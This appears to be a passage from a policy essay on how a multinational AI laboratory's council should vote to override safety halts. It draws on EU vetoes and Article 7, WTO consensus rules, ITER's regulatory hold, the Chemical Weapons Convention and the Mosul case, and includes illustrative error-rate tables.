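Maggi and Morelli also find that, for a middle range of δ, an organisation that makes both sensitive and technical decisions does best with unanimity for the sensitive ones and a majority for the rest. That would suit a laboratory whose council sets budgets by majority but lifts halts by unanimity. Maggi and Morelli expect majority rule to suit members with similar preferences because such members gain more from cooperating and so have more to lose by defecting. Posner and Sykes expect the same, but for a different reason.

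Whether this argument applies to an override depends on what an outvoted member could do in response. If the laboratory's computers are spread over nine countries and a training run needs all of them, a government could cut the power to its data centre. Most governments could do little except stop funding the laboratory if it owns a single site and employs its own staff. Founders who want a threshold below unanimity could make it easier to sustain by designing the laboratory so that no single member's cooperation is essential.

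Maggi and Morelli extend the model to actions that can succeed without everyone. If members can't enforce decisions and place a low value on future cooperation, the best they can achieve is for those who voted yes to act by themselves. But the extension assumes that members that stay out are largely unaffected, as Britain arguably was by the euro. That fits the profits from a restart much better than it fits the danger.

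### The price of the ninth vote

The basic model has no side payments, so a member that favours an action has no reason to vote against it. Maggi and Morelli later let supporters compensate opponents, which makes majority rule easier to sustain but tempts some supporters to vote no in the hope of being paid. A unanimity rule that allows such deals creates the same temptation, and each member can also demand a large payment because every vote is needed.

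Suppose the engineers have repaired the fault, and a restart would be worth €20 million to each of the nine members, but one refuses to vote for it without a payment. The other eight would gain €160 million from a restart, so they would be better off paying anything less than that than leaving the halt in place. The holdout would probably settle for less, since it also loses €20 million if the talks fail. But a government with little interest in the halted project loses less by waiting, so it can bargain for more.

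If several members hold out for payment, they may prevent a restart that all nine want. For example, if two governments each demand €100 million, the other seven would have to pay €200 million for a restart worth €140 million to them. With a six-vote threshold, the seven could restart without paying the two holdouts.

Governments can make such demands harder to abandon by announcing them in public. A minister who has told parliament that she will not approve the restart without a new data centre would be embarrassed to return without one. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models negotiators who can declare in advance that they will reject any offer below a certain level, where each declaration has some probability of binding the negotiator who made it. Under unanimity, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, in which the group wastes some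 of what it could have gained. Efficient equilibria exist only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough.

Someone outside the council can also buy a member's vote. Human Rights Watch points out that a foreign government can stop joint EU action on foreign policy by persuading just one of 27 governments. Similarly, a state with a competing AI programme might offer one member an investment or a trade deal to keep a mistaken halt in place, and it could outbid the other members if the delay was worth more to it than the restart was to them.

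### What the EU's veto record shows

The EU requires unanimity on matters including foreign policy, enlargement and parts of its budget. Ovádek's *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes* counts publicly reported cases since June 2011 in which a government blocked joint action, even temporarily, under a unanimity procedure. If a government blocks the same measure twice, that counts as two vetoes.

A version of the tracker with entries up to March 2025 lists 44 vetoes by 15 states. BB.lv's *Brussels urgently seeks ways to tame Orbán and other troublemakers* (2025) gives a total of 46, including 19 by Hungary. Heinz's *Is the EU’s own veto right a leverage tool?* (March 2026) gives 48, including 21 by Hungary and seven by Poland.

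Ovádek warns that these figures probably understate the use of vetoes. Some never become public, and officials may keep an issue off the agenda because they know a state will block it. Greece held up membership talks with what is now North Macedonia in this way for over a decade. A government that expects another to veto a measure can also stay silent and let the other take the blame. Human Rights Watch says EU diplomats also propose weaker statements because they fear a veto.

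The tracker gives equal weight to a blocked tax law and a blocked press statement. It also does not count the unanimous decisions that succeeded, so it cannot be used to calculate how often unanimity fails. Reported vetoes have become more common, but Ovádek says this may partly reflect changes in reporting and the increase in joint foreign policy statements since the Lisbon Treaty.

The concentration of vetoes is more useful to a laboratory's founders than the total. Hungary cast 44% of them, and the other 26 states together cast only 27 in almost fifteen years. Most governments seem to use the veto sparingly, at least in public, but under unanimity their restraint does not help much because one member can block a decision.

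### The €90 billion loan to Ukraine

In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic did not support the loan, so the other 24 members agreed to cover it, and in return the three promised not to block it, according to Global News' *Ukraine gets US$106B loan package from EU after Hungary changes vote*. But the EU budget would back the borrowing, and one part of the legislation still needed every government's consent.

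In late January, Russian oil stopped flowing through Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, attributes this to a Russian strike on a pumping station of the Druzhba pipeline. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, accused Ukraine of deliberately delaying the repairs, which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy denied.

In February, Hungary announced that it would veto the loan over the pipeline, according to Meduza's *EU approves large loan to Ukraine and 20th sanctions package against Russia* (2026). It also blocked a new sanctions package against Russia. Orbán maintained his veto at a summit on 19 March, but on 12 April he lost the Hungarian election to Péter Magyar, who said he would not block the money.

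Ukraine resumed the oil transit on 22 April. EU ambassadors approved the loan the same day, and formal approval followed on 23 April. OSW calls the resumption the direct reason Hungary withdrew its veto. But HotNews.ro's *Ungaria renunță la veto, iar UE face un pas major* notes that Ukraine's prospects had already improved with Orbán's defeat. After the election, Orbán could threaten only a few more weeks of delay because his successor had promised to lift the veto.

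It is therefore unclear how much the veto achieved. Hungary obtained a concession if Ukraine had been slowing the repairs, but if Ukraine was repairing the pipeline as fast as it could, the oil might have returned at about the same time anyway. In either case, the dispute delayed a loan the leaders had already agreed to, for a reason unrelated to the loan's terms.

The case also shows that exempting a member from the costs of a decision does not remove its leverage. Hungary would not have to pay for the loan, but the others still needed its vote. If a laboratory exempted a reluctant government from the cost of a restart and from liability for any accident, that government could still demand something else for its vote.

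Blocking continued after Orbán's government ended. In June Hungary alone opposed a joint letter needed for the next step in Ukraine's and Moldova's membership talks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Hungary blocks next steps toward Ukraine’s EU accession, Politico reports* (2026). Euronews' *Hungary set to lift veto on Ukraine's EU membership talks* (2026) reported that by October the new government was preparing to lift that veto. In November The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe’s Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026) reported that several prime ministers wanted to opt out of a €45 billion loan for Ukraine. Asking to opt out is much milder than a veto, but founders should not assume that a change of government would stop a persistent blocker.

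### Getting around a veto

EU governments have found several ways around one member's opposition. In December 2023, Hungary's Viktor Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. Two years later, the EU used a clause on economic emergencies to extend its freeze on Russian assets by qualified majority (*The Public's EU seeks to circumvent national vetoes*). FIIA, a Finnish research institute, says that strong pushback from key governments has repeatedly persuaded Hungary to withdraw its vetoes, but that the EU can't rely on such tactics alone.

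In a laboratory, some of these solutions would be dangerous. If eight governments lose patience with the ninth, they might copy the halted model to a data centre outside the laboratory and continue the work there. The halt would formally remain in force, but the safety authority would no longer be supervising the work. A threshold of seven or eight votes might protect the public better than unanimity, because the impatient governments would have a lawful way to restart and less reason to leave.

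A veto is also hard to abolish. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that the EU can't end its unanimity rule without a unanimous vote. Maggi and Morelli's model predicts that organisations will tend to move from unanimity to majority rule as they grow, but it does not include a member that demands something in return for its consent to the change. Founders who think they need unanimity at first could write an end date for it into the treaty. After that date, an override would take seven votes unless all nine members agreed to keep unanimity.

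### Hard bargaining or hostage-taking?

A member can back a demand with a veto without abusing it. In Verfassungsblog's *A Deal Is a Deal* (2026), Lucas Schramm distinguishes hard bargaining over the matter under negotiation from holding unrelated matters hostage. For example, a government that blocks sanctions until it gets a technical exemption is bargaining hard, while blocking them to obtain money frozen in a different dispute is hostage-taking.

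Schramm considers the Ukraine loan a clear case of hostage-taking. Hungary had accepted the deal in December, the deal already protected it from the cost, and it had found no new defect in the loan. He also lists earlier examples, including one from 2022, when Hungary blocked aid to Ukraine during its dispute with the EU over frozen funds.

A commenter on the article objects that linking unrelated issues is central to politics, and asks why some links should be illegitimate. Schramm himself accepts that package deals are often necessary. The commenter has a point about most council business, since members with different priorities can all gain by trading votes. The objection is weaker for a safety halt. If a member trades its vote for a data centre, the council can no longer infer anything from that vote about whether the model is safe, and a government with real doubts might also be willing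 to make such a trade.

Under this distinction, a member that will approve a restart only after a further test is bargaining hard, even if the test is expensive and the other members think it unnecessary. But some demands fit both categories. Suppose a government says it can't judge the repair unless its own scientists receive a copy of the model. Independent testing is a reasonable safety measure, but the copy would also give that government a valuable technology.

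Governments rarely admit to hostage-taking. Patrick Müller, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that Hungary tries to hide the link between its vetoes and its other demands. They explain that admitting the link would weaken a government's leverage and expose it to legal and political risks. In the pipeline dispute, however, Orbán stated his condition openly, and oil transit clearly had nothing to do with the terms of a loan.

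An outsider would find it much harder to judge a dispute over AI safety. The test results might be secret, and competent specialists might disagree about them. A government could also make its real demand in private.

A blocking government's response to new evidence can help indicate whether it is a hostage-taker or a sincere doubter. Suppose that one in four blocking governments is a hostage-taker. After the engineers answer its stated objection, a hostage-taker raises another 80% of the time, while a sincere doubter does so 20% of the time. A government that raises a second objection then has a 57% chance of being a hostage-taker. If it raises a third after another satisfactory answer, the chance is 84%. These figures are illustrative and assume that each response is independent. Waiting for proof also helps a hostage-taker, because each round of tests prolongs the halt.

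A treaty could make invented safety objections easier to spot by requiring each member that votes against a restart to state its objection in writing, along with the evidence that would change its mind. A member could still invent an objection, but if the engineers met its condition and it then changed that condition, it would have to explain why. This seems a minimum safeguard for a rule that lets one government decide the outcome. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of its main treaty, but only for serious breaches of its values, so the procedure would not cover an ordinary dispute over a vote.

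### Two consensus rules at the World Trade Organization

Under a unanimity rule, the default outcome stands when members disagree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) calls its version of the rule consensus, which means that no member present formally objects. It has used the rule both to make decisions easy to block and to make them almost impossible to block.

Under the earlier trade agreement, the GATT, a panel of experts ruled on disputes between governments. Its report took effect only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Since 1995, adoption has been automatic unless the members all agree to reject the report or one of the parties appeals. To block a report without appealing, the losing government would have to persuade every other member, including the government that won.

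| Decision | What takes consensus or unanimity | Result if members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| GATT panel report | Adopting it | The report has no effect |
| WTO panel report, if nobody appeals | Rejecting it | The report takes effect |
| Appointing a WTO appeal judge | Appointing the judge | The seat stays empty |
| Override in a laboratory | Lifting the halt | The halt stays |
| Restart that the safety authority recommends | Rejecting the restart | The work restarts |

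The last row shows a way to keep a strict override rule without letting one member block every restart. When the authority was satisfied with a repair, its decision to end the halt would take effect unless all nine members rejected it. Founders who think this gives the authority too much power could lower the number of votes needed to reject a restart to six or seven. In both cases, a single member could block only restarts that the authority opposed.

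The third row shows how a government can defeat such a rule indirectly. The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear an appeal. From 2017 the United States refused to agree to new appointments, and in December 2019 the number of judges fell below three. The last judge's term ended in November 2020. About 130 members backed a proposal to begin filling the seats, but the United States was still blocking it in 2025.

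A panel report can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after the EU won a case over nickel exports. One member's power over appointments has largely restored the blocking power that the 1995 reform removed. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the agreement does not bind the rest.

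The American block on appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body looks more like hard bargaining than hostage-taking, because successive administrations objected to the body itself, complaining that it had exceeded its powers. But the block affects the other members in much the same way as hostage-taking would, and they have not been able to satisfy the objection.

A laboratory could repeat this mistake if it needed unanimity to appoint the safety authority's leaders. One government could block appointments until the authority had too few members to make decisions, and then nobody could order a new halt. If existing halts continued by default, only the council could lift them. The treaty could prevent this by keeping officials in their posts until the council replaced them, and by letting an independent panel fill a vacancy after a fixed period.

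### ITER and its host's regulator

Some halts are not subject to a council's vote. ITER, the fusion project whose weighted votes were described earlier, is under construction in southern France. On 25 January 2022, France's nuclear safety regulator, then called ASN, refused to let the project begin assembling the reactor's main vessel.

ASN (2022) gave several reasons. ITER's radiation maps did not show that it could limit people's exposure, and it had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight the building would have to support. The first two sections of the vessel also had the wrong dimensions, so ASN could not be sure that the planned welding would work. The regulator urged ITER not to make changes to those sections that would be hard to reverse.

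Perrier (2022), then head of ITER's safety and quality department, explains in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that ITER needs the regulator's approval to pass each such hold point. The agreement that created ITER also requires it to follow French nuclear safety law. The ITER Council, where its seven members vote, therefore appears to have had no power to lift the hold, even by unanimity. This fits the council's language in June 2026, when it welcomed the regulator's separate decision to exempt the vessel from certain pressure-equipment rules (ITER, 2026).

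The hold lasted well beyond its first year. In its report on 2025, the regulator, now called ASNR, wrote that assembly of the vessel still needed its authorisation and that ITER planned to apply in 2026. Repairs to the vessel sections also contributed to the delay, and in September 2022 ITER interrupted work on the larger modules that contain them (*ITER's Vacuum vessel repair*).

Other construction could continue during the hold. In July 2026, ITER placed the sixth of nine modules in the reactor pit, almost six months ahead of schedule (ITER 2026). The hold covers welding the sections together, the step that ITER regards as irreversible. An AI laboratory could likewise halt a model's release while letting staff study it in isolation, if the fault allowed it. A narrow halt wastes less, so a holdout could demand only smaller concessions for agreeing to end it.

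If an outside regulator decides when to restart, members have no votes to sell. The council also loses its means of correcting a mistake, though the laboratory might be able to challenge the regulator in court. The main concern is that the host government could influence the regulator to keep the laboratory closed, use the closure to extract concessions, and say that it had no control over the decision.

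### A kill switch for every founder

The kill switches in Forethought's Intelsat-style draft could give every founder a similar power. The draft does not specify whether one founder could use them alone, or whether a founder could stop only the data centres on its own territory. The treaty text in the appendix does not mention the switches.

If one founding government could stop every data centre, it could undo any override. This power would go further than a veto over overrides, because the government could also stop work that the safety authority had never halted. But its use would be more visible. A government can withhold a vote by abstaining or asking for more time, whereas everyone would notice a shutdown and the laboratory could record who caused it.

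If the switches are meant to prevent an American takeover, it makes sense to let each founder act alone and at once, since the others might hesitate. But then any one of the nine founders could also misuse its switch. If each had a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is about 37%. If two founders had to act together, the chance that at least two would misuse their switches in the same year would be about 7%.

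As a compromise, any founder could be allowed to stop the machines for three days. They would then restart unless the safety authority ordered a halt or a second founder supported the stop. This would let a government react to an emergency without being able to block the project for months on its own. The time limit would be hard to enforce against a founder that physically controlled a data centre, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. In a real takeover attempt, the other founders would have only three days to find a second government willing to act.

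## Should the state whose project is halted be kept out of the vote?

So far every member of the council has voted on every override, including the government whose project was halted. That government is likely to vote for a restart whatever the tests showed. Keeping it out would follow the old legal principle that nobody should judge their own case.

### Mosul and the Security Council

In the early 1920s Britain and Turkey both claimed the province of Mosul, Britain on behalf of Iraq, which it governed under a League of Nations mandate. Under the Treaty of Lausanne (1923), the dispute would go to the League's Council if the two could not agree. The Council's decisions normally had to be unanimous, and both governments would have a representative on it. If both votes counted, either government could veto a frontier it disliked.

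The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, gave an advisory opinion on the problem in November 1925. It concluded that the Council had to be unanimous, but that the votes of Britain and Turkey did not count towards unanimity. Their representatives could still speak and vote. The Council awarded the province to Iraq the following month, and Turkey accepted the frontier in 1926.

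The United Nations Charter applies the principle more narrowly. Under Article 27(3), a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully. A decision still needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, however many abstain. If one of the five permanent members has to abstain, it cannot use its veto. But the duty does not cover enforcement measures such as sanctions or military action, so a permanent member can still veto the measures that would harm it most.

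Members of the UN Security Council now rarely observe even their limited duty to abstain from votes on disputes to which they are parties. A government can claim that the Council is discussing a "situation" and not a dispute, and the UN Charter does not specify who decides. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. Norway objected that Russia should have abstained as a party to the dispute, but the veto stood. A joint laboratory's treaty would need to specify who decides which state must stay out of a vote.

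### How the EU excludes a member

When a member state is accused of endangering or breaching the EU's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law, that state has no vote on the EU's response and is not counted in the total. Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out how the EU can act in such cases, and Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) contains the voting rules.

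| Decision | Majority | Votes needed if all 27 states counted | Votes needed from the other 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a clear risk of a serious breach | Four-fifths of the Council | 22 | 21 |
| There is a serious and persistent breach | Unanimity among national leaders | No vote against, including the state's own | No vote against |
| Suspend some of the state's rights | 72% of the states, with 65% of the population | 20 | 19 |

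Abstentions do not prevent the leaders from finding a serious breach. The state concerned can present its case before either finding. If it later loses its vote in the Council, it must still meet all its obligations as a member.

Kochenov (2017), in *Busting the myths nuclear*, traces the idea of such a procedure to 1978, when the European Commission considered one before Greece joined. The first version, in the Treaty of Amsterdam, covered only a serious and persistent breach. When the far-right FPÖ entered Austria's government in 2000, the other 14 members imposed sanctions of their own, which Kochenov considers illegal. The Treaty of Nice then added the warning stage, with its lower threshold. Kochenov points out that the EU can skip the warning and go straight to deciding whether a breach exists.

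He also argues that four-fifths is easier to reach than it looks, because the accused state cannot vote. Excluding it lowers the number of votes needed only from 22 to 21. Exclusion matters far more at the next stage, where the accused state could otherwise stop the proceedings alone.

Small differences in counting rules can still decide a result. In September 2018 the European Parliament voted by 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions, to start the procedure against Hungary. Article 354 requires two-thirds of the votes cast. The proposal received 69% if abstentions were left out and 65% if they were counted. Hungary challenged the result, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that abstentions were not votes cast.

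### Removing a yes instead of a no

Article 7 removes a vote that would almost certainly go against the proposal, because no government is likely to support sanctions on itself. By contrast, excluding the state whose project is halted removes a vote that would almost certainly favour the override, which makes the override harder to pass.

The method of counting also affects the two cases differently. Suppose a proposal needs a share *s* of *n* members. The table shows how many votes, before rounding up, its supporters need from members other than the interested state.

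| The interested state would vote | It votes | It has no vote but stays in the total | It leaves the total too |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, as under Article 7 | *sn* | *sn* | *sn* − *s* |
| Yes, as on an override | *sn* − 1 | *sn* | *sn* − *s* |

Excluding the accused state's no vote helps the supporters of a sanction only if that state is also removed from the total used to calculate the threshold.

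Barring the halted state from voting on an override leaves the supporters with one fewer vote. Leaving the state out of the total as well reduces the number of votes needed, which offsets two-thirds of that loss under a two-thirds rule and all of it under unanimity. Votes are whole numbers, so on a small council the result depends on rounding.

| Rule on a council of nine | Votes needed from the other eight if the halted state votes yes | If it has no vote but the total stays at nine | If the total falls to eight |
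|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Unanimity | 8 | Override impossible | 8 |

If a laboratory required unanimity and took away the halted state's vote but still counted that state in the total, it could never override a halt. If it also removed the state from the total, the exclusion would make no difference, because the halted state would have voted yes anyway. Under a three-quarters rule, removing the state from the total also cancels the effect of excluding it.

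The next table shows how each requirement affects the quality of the decision, assuming that the other eight members judge the halt independently and are each right 70% of the time.

| Votes needed from the other eight | Burden of proof that justifies it | Warranted halts lifted | Mistaken halts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 to 1 | 19% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 1 to 5.4 | 5.8% | 19% |
| 6 | 5.4 to 30 | 1.1% | 45% |
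| 7 | 30 to 161 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 8 | 161 to 879 | 0.007% | 94% |

With a burden of proof of 10, the council should require six votes from the other eight members, and with a burden of 40 it should require seven. These are the same thresholds as for nine independent members. The halted state's yes vote provides no evidence about the model. If it counts towards the six, only five of the other members need to vote yes, and the council would lift about five times as many warranted halts.

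If a treaty excludes the halted state and requires less than unanimity, it should therefore keep the threshold as a fixed number of votes. If it required "three-quarters of the members entitled to vote", six of the other eight members could override the halt, which is too few for a burden of 40.

Founders could achieve nearly the same thing by letting the halted state vote and raising the threshold from six votes to seven. If the halted state voted to override, six other members would still have to agree. This would avoid the question of which state to exclude, but it would be too strict for a halt that affected all nine members equally. No member's vote would then be predictable, so an override would need seven members to be persuaded on the merits, when six should be enough.

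### A hostage-taker keeps its vote

Excluding the state whose project is halted does not restrain a member holding out for concessions, because such a member usually has no special interest in the project. In the earlier example, the sixth government wanted a data centre on its territory, which had nothing to do with the model, so a conflict-of-interest rule would not have excluded it.

Excluding the halted state also gives more leverage to a member that would trade its vote for concessions. If a restart needs six votes from nine members, it takes four members to block it, but only three when the halted state can't vote. Suppose two members sincerely doubt the repair. If the halted state can vote, two more members must withhold their votes to keep the halt in place. If it can't, any one of the other six can keep the halt in place by withholding its vote. The halted state would probably offer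 the most for a restart, and it can still make offers when it has no vote.

Excluding the state whose project is halted hinders a coalition that includes it, much as a higher threshold would. If the state belongs to the coalition of five described earlier and an override takes six votes, excluding it means the coalition must win over two of the four outsiders instead of one. The coalition would also need two outsiders if every state could vote and the threshold were seven.

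### Poland and Hungary

Excluding one state may not be enough if it has a reliable ally. In January 2016 Viktor Orbán announced that Hungary would block any Article 7 sanctions against Poland, whose government was refusing to publish key rulings of its Constitutional Court. Poland later promised to do the same for Hungary. All the other EU members must agree before a serious breach can be found, so either country could protect the other with one vote against.

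In Verfassungsblog's *Can Poland be Sanctioned by the EU?* (2016), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele suggested a way to keep Hungary from vetoing action against Poland. The EU could first issue the four-fifths warning to both countries, which neither had enough votes to block. Scheppele argued that a state under such a warning should then have no vote on whether another state had committed a serious breach. Otherwise a government accused of undermining the EU's values could decide whether the EU defended them elsewhere. Kochenov also thought it essential to start proceedings against both countries. He wrote that the Commission had given Hungary the veto by acting against Poland alone.

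The main objection came from readers of Scheppele's article. Manuel Müller pointed out that Article 354 excludes "the Member State in question" and does not mention other states with cases of their own. He thought excluding both made sense but was hard to justify from the wording. Gábor Halmai agreed that neither treaty article supported the exclusion.

Painot (2024), in *The Use of Article 7 as a Protection Tool*, defends excluding both states under the doctrine of *effet utile*, by which lawyers resolve doubts about a text by choosing the reading that lets it work. A court might therefore accept Scheppele's proposal, but the doctrine applies only if the text is in doubt, and Müller's reading is the more natural one. The EU's Court of Justice can review whether the Council followed Article 354, so it might have had to settle the question, but no case reached that stage.

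The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the Parliament started the one against Hungary in September 2018. The Council did not vote in either case, even on a warning. The promised vetoes cannot fully explain this, because six of the other 26 governments would have had to withhold their votes to stop a warning, and Poland and Hungary could each withhold only one vote in the other's case. The other governments may have wanted to avoid a confrontation, or may have seen no point in a warning that could not lead to sanctions.

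Voters replaced both governments. Poland's new government took office in December 2023, and the Commission ended the case in May 2024. Hungary's procedure was still open when Péter Magyar replaced Orbán in 2026. By November his government had changed more than a hundred laws to restore judicial independence and fight corruption, according to the Croatian news site tportal.

In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end Article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026) gave early 2027 as the likely date for the European Parliament's final decision. The date was later brought forward to December. After a debate on 24 November, tportal reported that ending the procedure would take a two-thirds majority in the Parliament, which those in favour of ending it did not yet have. Magyar's political family, the centre-right European People's Party, wanted to end it, while Socialists and Greens were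 more cautious. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) reported that the liberal Sophie Wilmès was open to reconsidering the case.

Orbán's allies also wanted to close the case, but for the opposite reason, because they had always considered it blackmail. They were preparing a rival resolution demanding that the case end immediately and unconditionally, according to Gondola's *A Patrióták a Magyarországgal szembeni 7-es cikk szerinti eljárás azonnali lezárását követelik* (2026). As of 4 December, the Parliament had not voted.

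The mutual promise therefore never came to a vote, and nobody knows whether excluding both states would have survived a legal challenge. A laboratory's founders can avoid this uncertainty by specifying in the treaty whether a state whose own project is halted may vote on another state's.

### Allied states in a laboratory

An ally can help a halted state much less under a six-vote rule than Hungary could have helped Poland under unanimity. Hungary's vote alone could have protected Poland, but a halted state's ally can supply only one of the six votes needed for a restart.

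Suppose the safety authority halts A's project, and B has promised to support A whatever the evidence. The other seven members judge independently and are each right 70% of the time.

| Who votes under a two-thirds rule | Votes needed | Warranted halts lifted | Mistaken halts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 of 9 | 13% | 13% |
| Everyone except A | 6 of 8 | 2.9% | 35% |
| Everyone except A and B, total stays at nine | 6 of 7 | 0.4% | 67% |
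| Everyone except A and B, total falls to seven | 5 of 7 | 2.9% | 35% |

Excluding only A removes most of the danger. If the council also excludes B and reduces the total used to set the threshold, nothing changes, because the threshold falls by one and B was certain to vote to lift the halt. If it excludes B but keeps the total at nine, it lifts very few warranted halts but leaves two-thirds of the mistaken ones in place.

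It would also be hard to prove that B was an ally. Orbán announced his promise, but two governments in a laboratory could make theirs in private. Scheppele's proposal avoids this problem with a formal test. An equivalent rule for the laboratory would bar a member with a halted project from voting on any other halt.

If every state with a halted project were excluded, the safety authority could remove voters by halting their projects. If it halted three members' projects at once, only six members could vote, and a six-vote override would need all of them. If each judged correctly 70% of the time, they would leave 88% of mistaken halts in place. The authority might have good reasons for all three halts, such as a faulty component shared by the projects. But it should not be able to determine who reviews its decisions, even by accident. It is probably better to exclude only the state whose project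 is at issue and rely on the threshold to limit what its allies can do.

### Excluding both sides

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a closer precedent for a safety halt. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the rules. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, by a three-quarters majority of all its members. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision.

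A vote to stop an inspection resembles an override, because it cancels a precaution that otherwise goes ahead. The inspected state is in the same position as a state whose project is halted, and would almost certainly vote to stop the inspection. Excluding that state therefore protects the inspection, whereas excluding the accused state under Article 7 helps the sanction pass.

The Executive Council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both states sit on the council, all 31 must come from the other 39 members, or 79% of those who can vote. Any nine of them can therefore prevent the inspection from being stopped by withholding their votes. If the two states could vote, they would presumably vote on opposite sides, so 30 votes from the other 39 would be enough. Excluding them raises the number needed from the other members by one because the threshold is still based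 on all 41 members.

In the convention's first quarter-century, no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the council apparently never had occasion to use this power. The rule may have discouraged frivolous requests, but states had other reasons not to request inspections, including the harm an accusation could do to diplomatic relations. They could also first ask the suspected state for clarification, which it must provide within ten days. The convention shows that governments were willing to accept a rule excluding both sides of a dispute from the vote, but it provides no evidence of how they would behave in such a vote.

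The grounds for stopping an inspection are also narrower than those for an override. The council can stop one only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope, not merely because most members believe the suspected state is innocent. A laboratory with an equally narrow rule could lift an abusive halt but not one called by honest mistake. This is a bigger problem for a halt, which may continue for months, than for an inspection, which ends by itself.

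In a laboratory, the safety authority orders the halt, so there may be no requesting state to exclude. Treating the member whose scientists first reported the danger as the requesting state, and excluding it, would discourage governments from reporting problems. A better candidate for exclusion is a member that would gain from keeping the project idle. If A and B have competing projects, and B would receive A's computing time during a halt, B has as strong an interest in the outcome as A.

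Excluding both A and B makes little difference if the threshold falls with the number of voters. If A and B vote against each other under a six-vote rule, a restart needs five of the other seven members. If neither votes and the threshold becomes two-thirds of the remaining seven, a restart still needs five. But if the threshold stays at six, any two of the seven can block the restart, which makes hostage-taking much easier.

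Under unanimity the difference is large, because B can veto a restart. Excluding both A and B, and removing them from the total, would let the other seven restart the project without paying B. The court adopted the same solution for Mosul. Among the cases considered here, this is the only one in which exclusion clearly reduces hostage-taking, and then only by a member with a recognised interest in the project.

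A laboratory could copy another of the convention's safeguards. After an inspection, the Executive Council reviews whether the state that requested it abused its right to do so and, if so, considers making that state bear some of the cost. Both that state and the inspected state can take part in the review. A laboratory's council could review a long halt after it ended and charge a member that had blocked the restart in bad faith part of the cost of the idle machines. The council would still have to distinguish bad faith from sincere doubt, but it would not hold up a project while it decided.

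### Who is the halted state?

Article 7 concerns the conduct of one government, so there is seldom any doubt about which state must stay out of the vote. A training run may involve several states. Suppose A provides most of the money, B hosts the computers, a company from C is the main contractor, and D has an agreement to use the finished model first. All four would lose from a long halt.

If all four had to stay out of the vote, only five members would remain, and a six-vote override would be impossible. The treaty could instead require two-thirds of the remaining members, which rounds up to four votes. If each of the five were right 70% of the time, the council would lift 3.1% of warranted halts and keep 47% of mistaken ones. Those error rates might be acceptable, but any two members could block a restart, and the decision would fall to a small group that had invested little in the project.

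Excluding only A is simpler, but B, C and D may be just as eager to restart. A would also have a reason to hide its role. It could pay for the project through a national company or ask a friendly government to act as the official sponsor. In a venture like EFAI, a single run might use money and machines from all seven states, and excluding every interested state would then leave nobody to vote.

A workable definition of "the state whose project is halted" would probably have to be narrow and miss some conflicts of interest. The treaty could exclude the member that proposed the project and any member that paid more than half of its direct costs. If the laboratory paid for a run from its common budget, every member could vote, even if one contributed more than the rest. Members with smaller interests could declare them and vote.

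When the council approves a project, it should record who would count as the halted state, before any member knows how a later vote might go. Ownership and contracts can change, so an independent legal officer would need to update the record. The safety authority shouldn't do this, because it would be choosing who could review its own halts. The council shouldn't decide by a vote after the halt either, since the majority could exclude an opponent by declaring that it had an interest in the project.

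The halted state should still be able to speak. Its engineers may know the model better than anyone else, and they may have found an error in the authority's tests. Article 7 gives the accused state a hearing, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state the right and the duty to demonstrate its compliance. A halted state could present its evidence and answer questions, then leave before the other members discussed the decision.

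### Would the largest funder accept exclusion?

Excluding a member is hardest when its vote carries the most weight. In the double majority discussed earlier, A pays 40% of the budget. If A can't vote on its own project but the majority is still calculated from the whole budget, a restart needs the support of members paying more than 50 of the remaining 60 percentage points. B, C or D could then block it alone, and any two of the smallest payers could block it together.

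Removing A's contribution from the total avoids this. A restart would then need five members that together provided more than half of the remaining 60 points, and blocking it would take at least three members. Keeping the total fixed helps the council judge the evidence better when votes are equal, but it can make an override nearly impossible when votes are weighted by funding. In the "Intelsat for AGI" draft, the United States would hold 52%, so if it were excluded, the other members could not reach even a simple majority of the original total.

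A large funder would have good reasons to refuse to be kept out of the vote. Members that paid very little would decide how long its project stayed idle. The Security Council's permanent members accepted a duty to abstain from votes on their own disputes only when the Council was seeking a peaceful settlement, and they have seldom observed it. A government that pays for a frontier laboratory may see a halt to its main project as closer to enforcement, where that duty does not apply.

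A might accept a milder form of exclusion. The Mosul opinion allowed the interested states to vote but did not count their votes. Under that rule, A could put its position on record and show its parliament that it had objected to the halt. The founders could also let every halted state vote and require seven votes instead of six for projects with a named sponsor, though this works only if all states have equal votes. If A was always going to vote yes, the higher threshold would have the same effect as excluding it under a six-vote rule, and it might be easier to defend at home.

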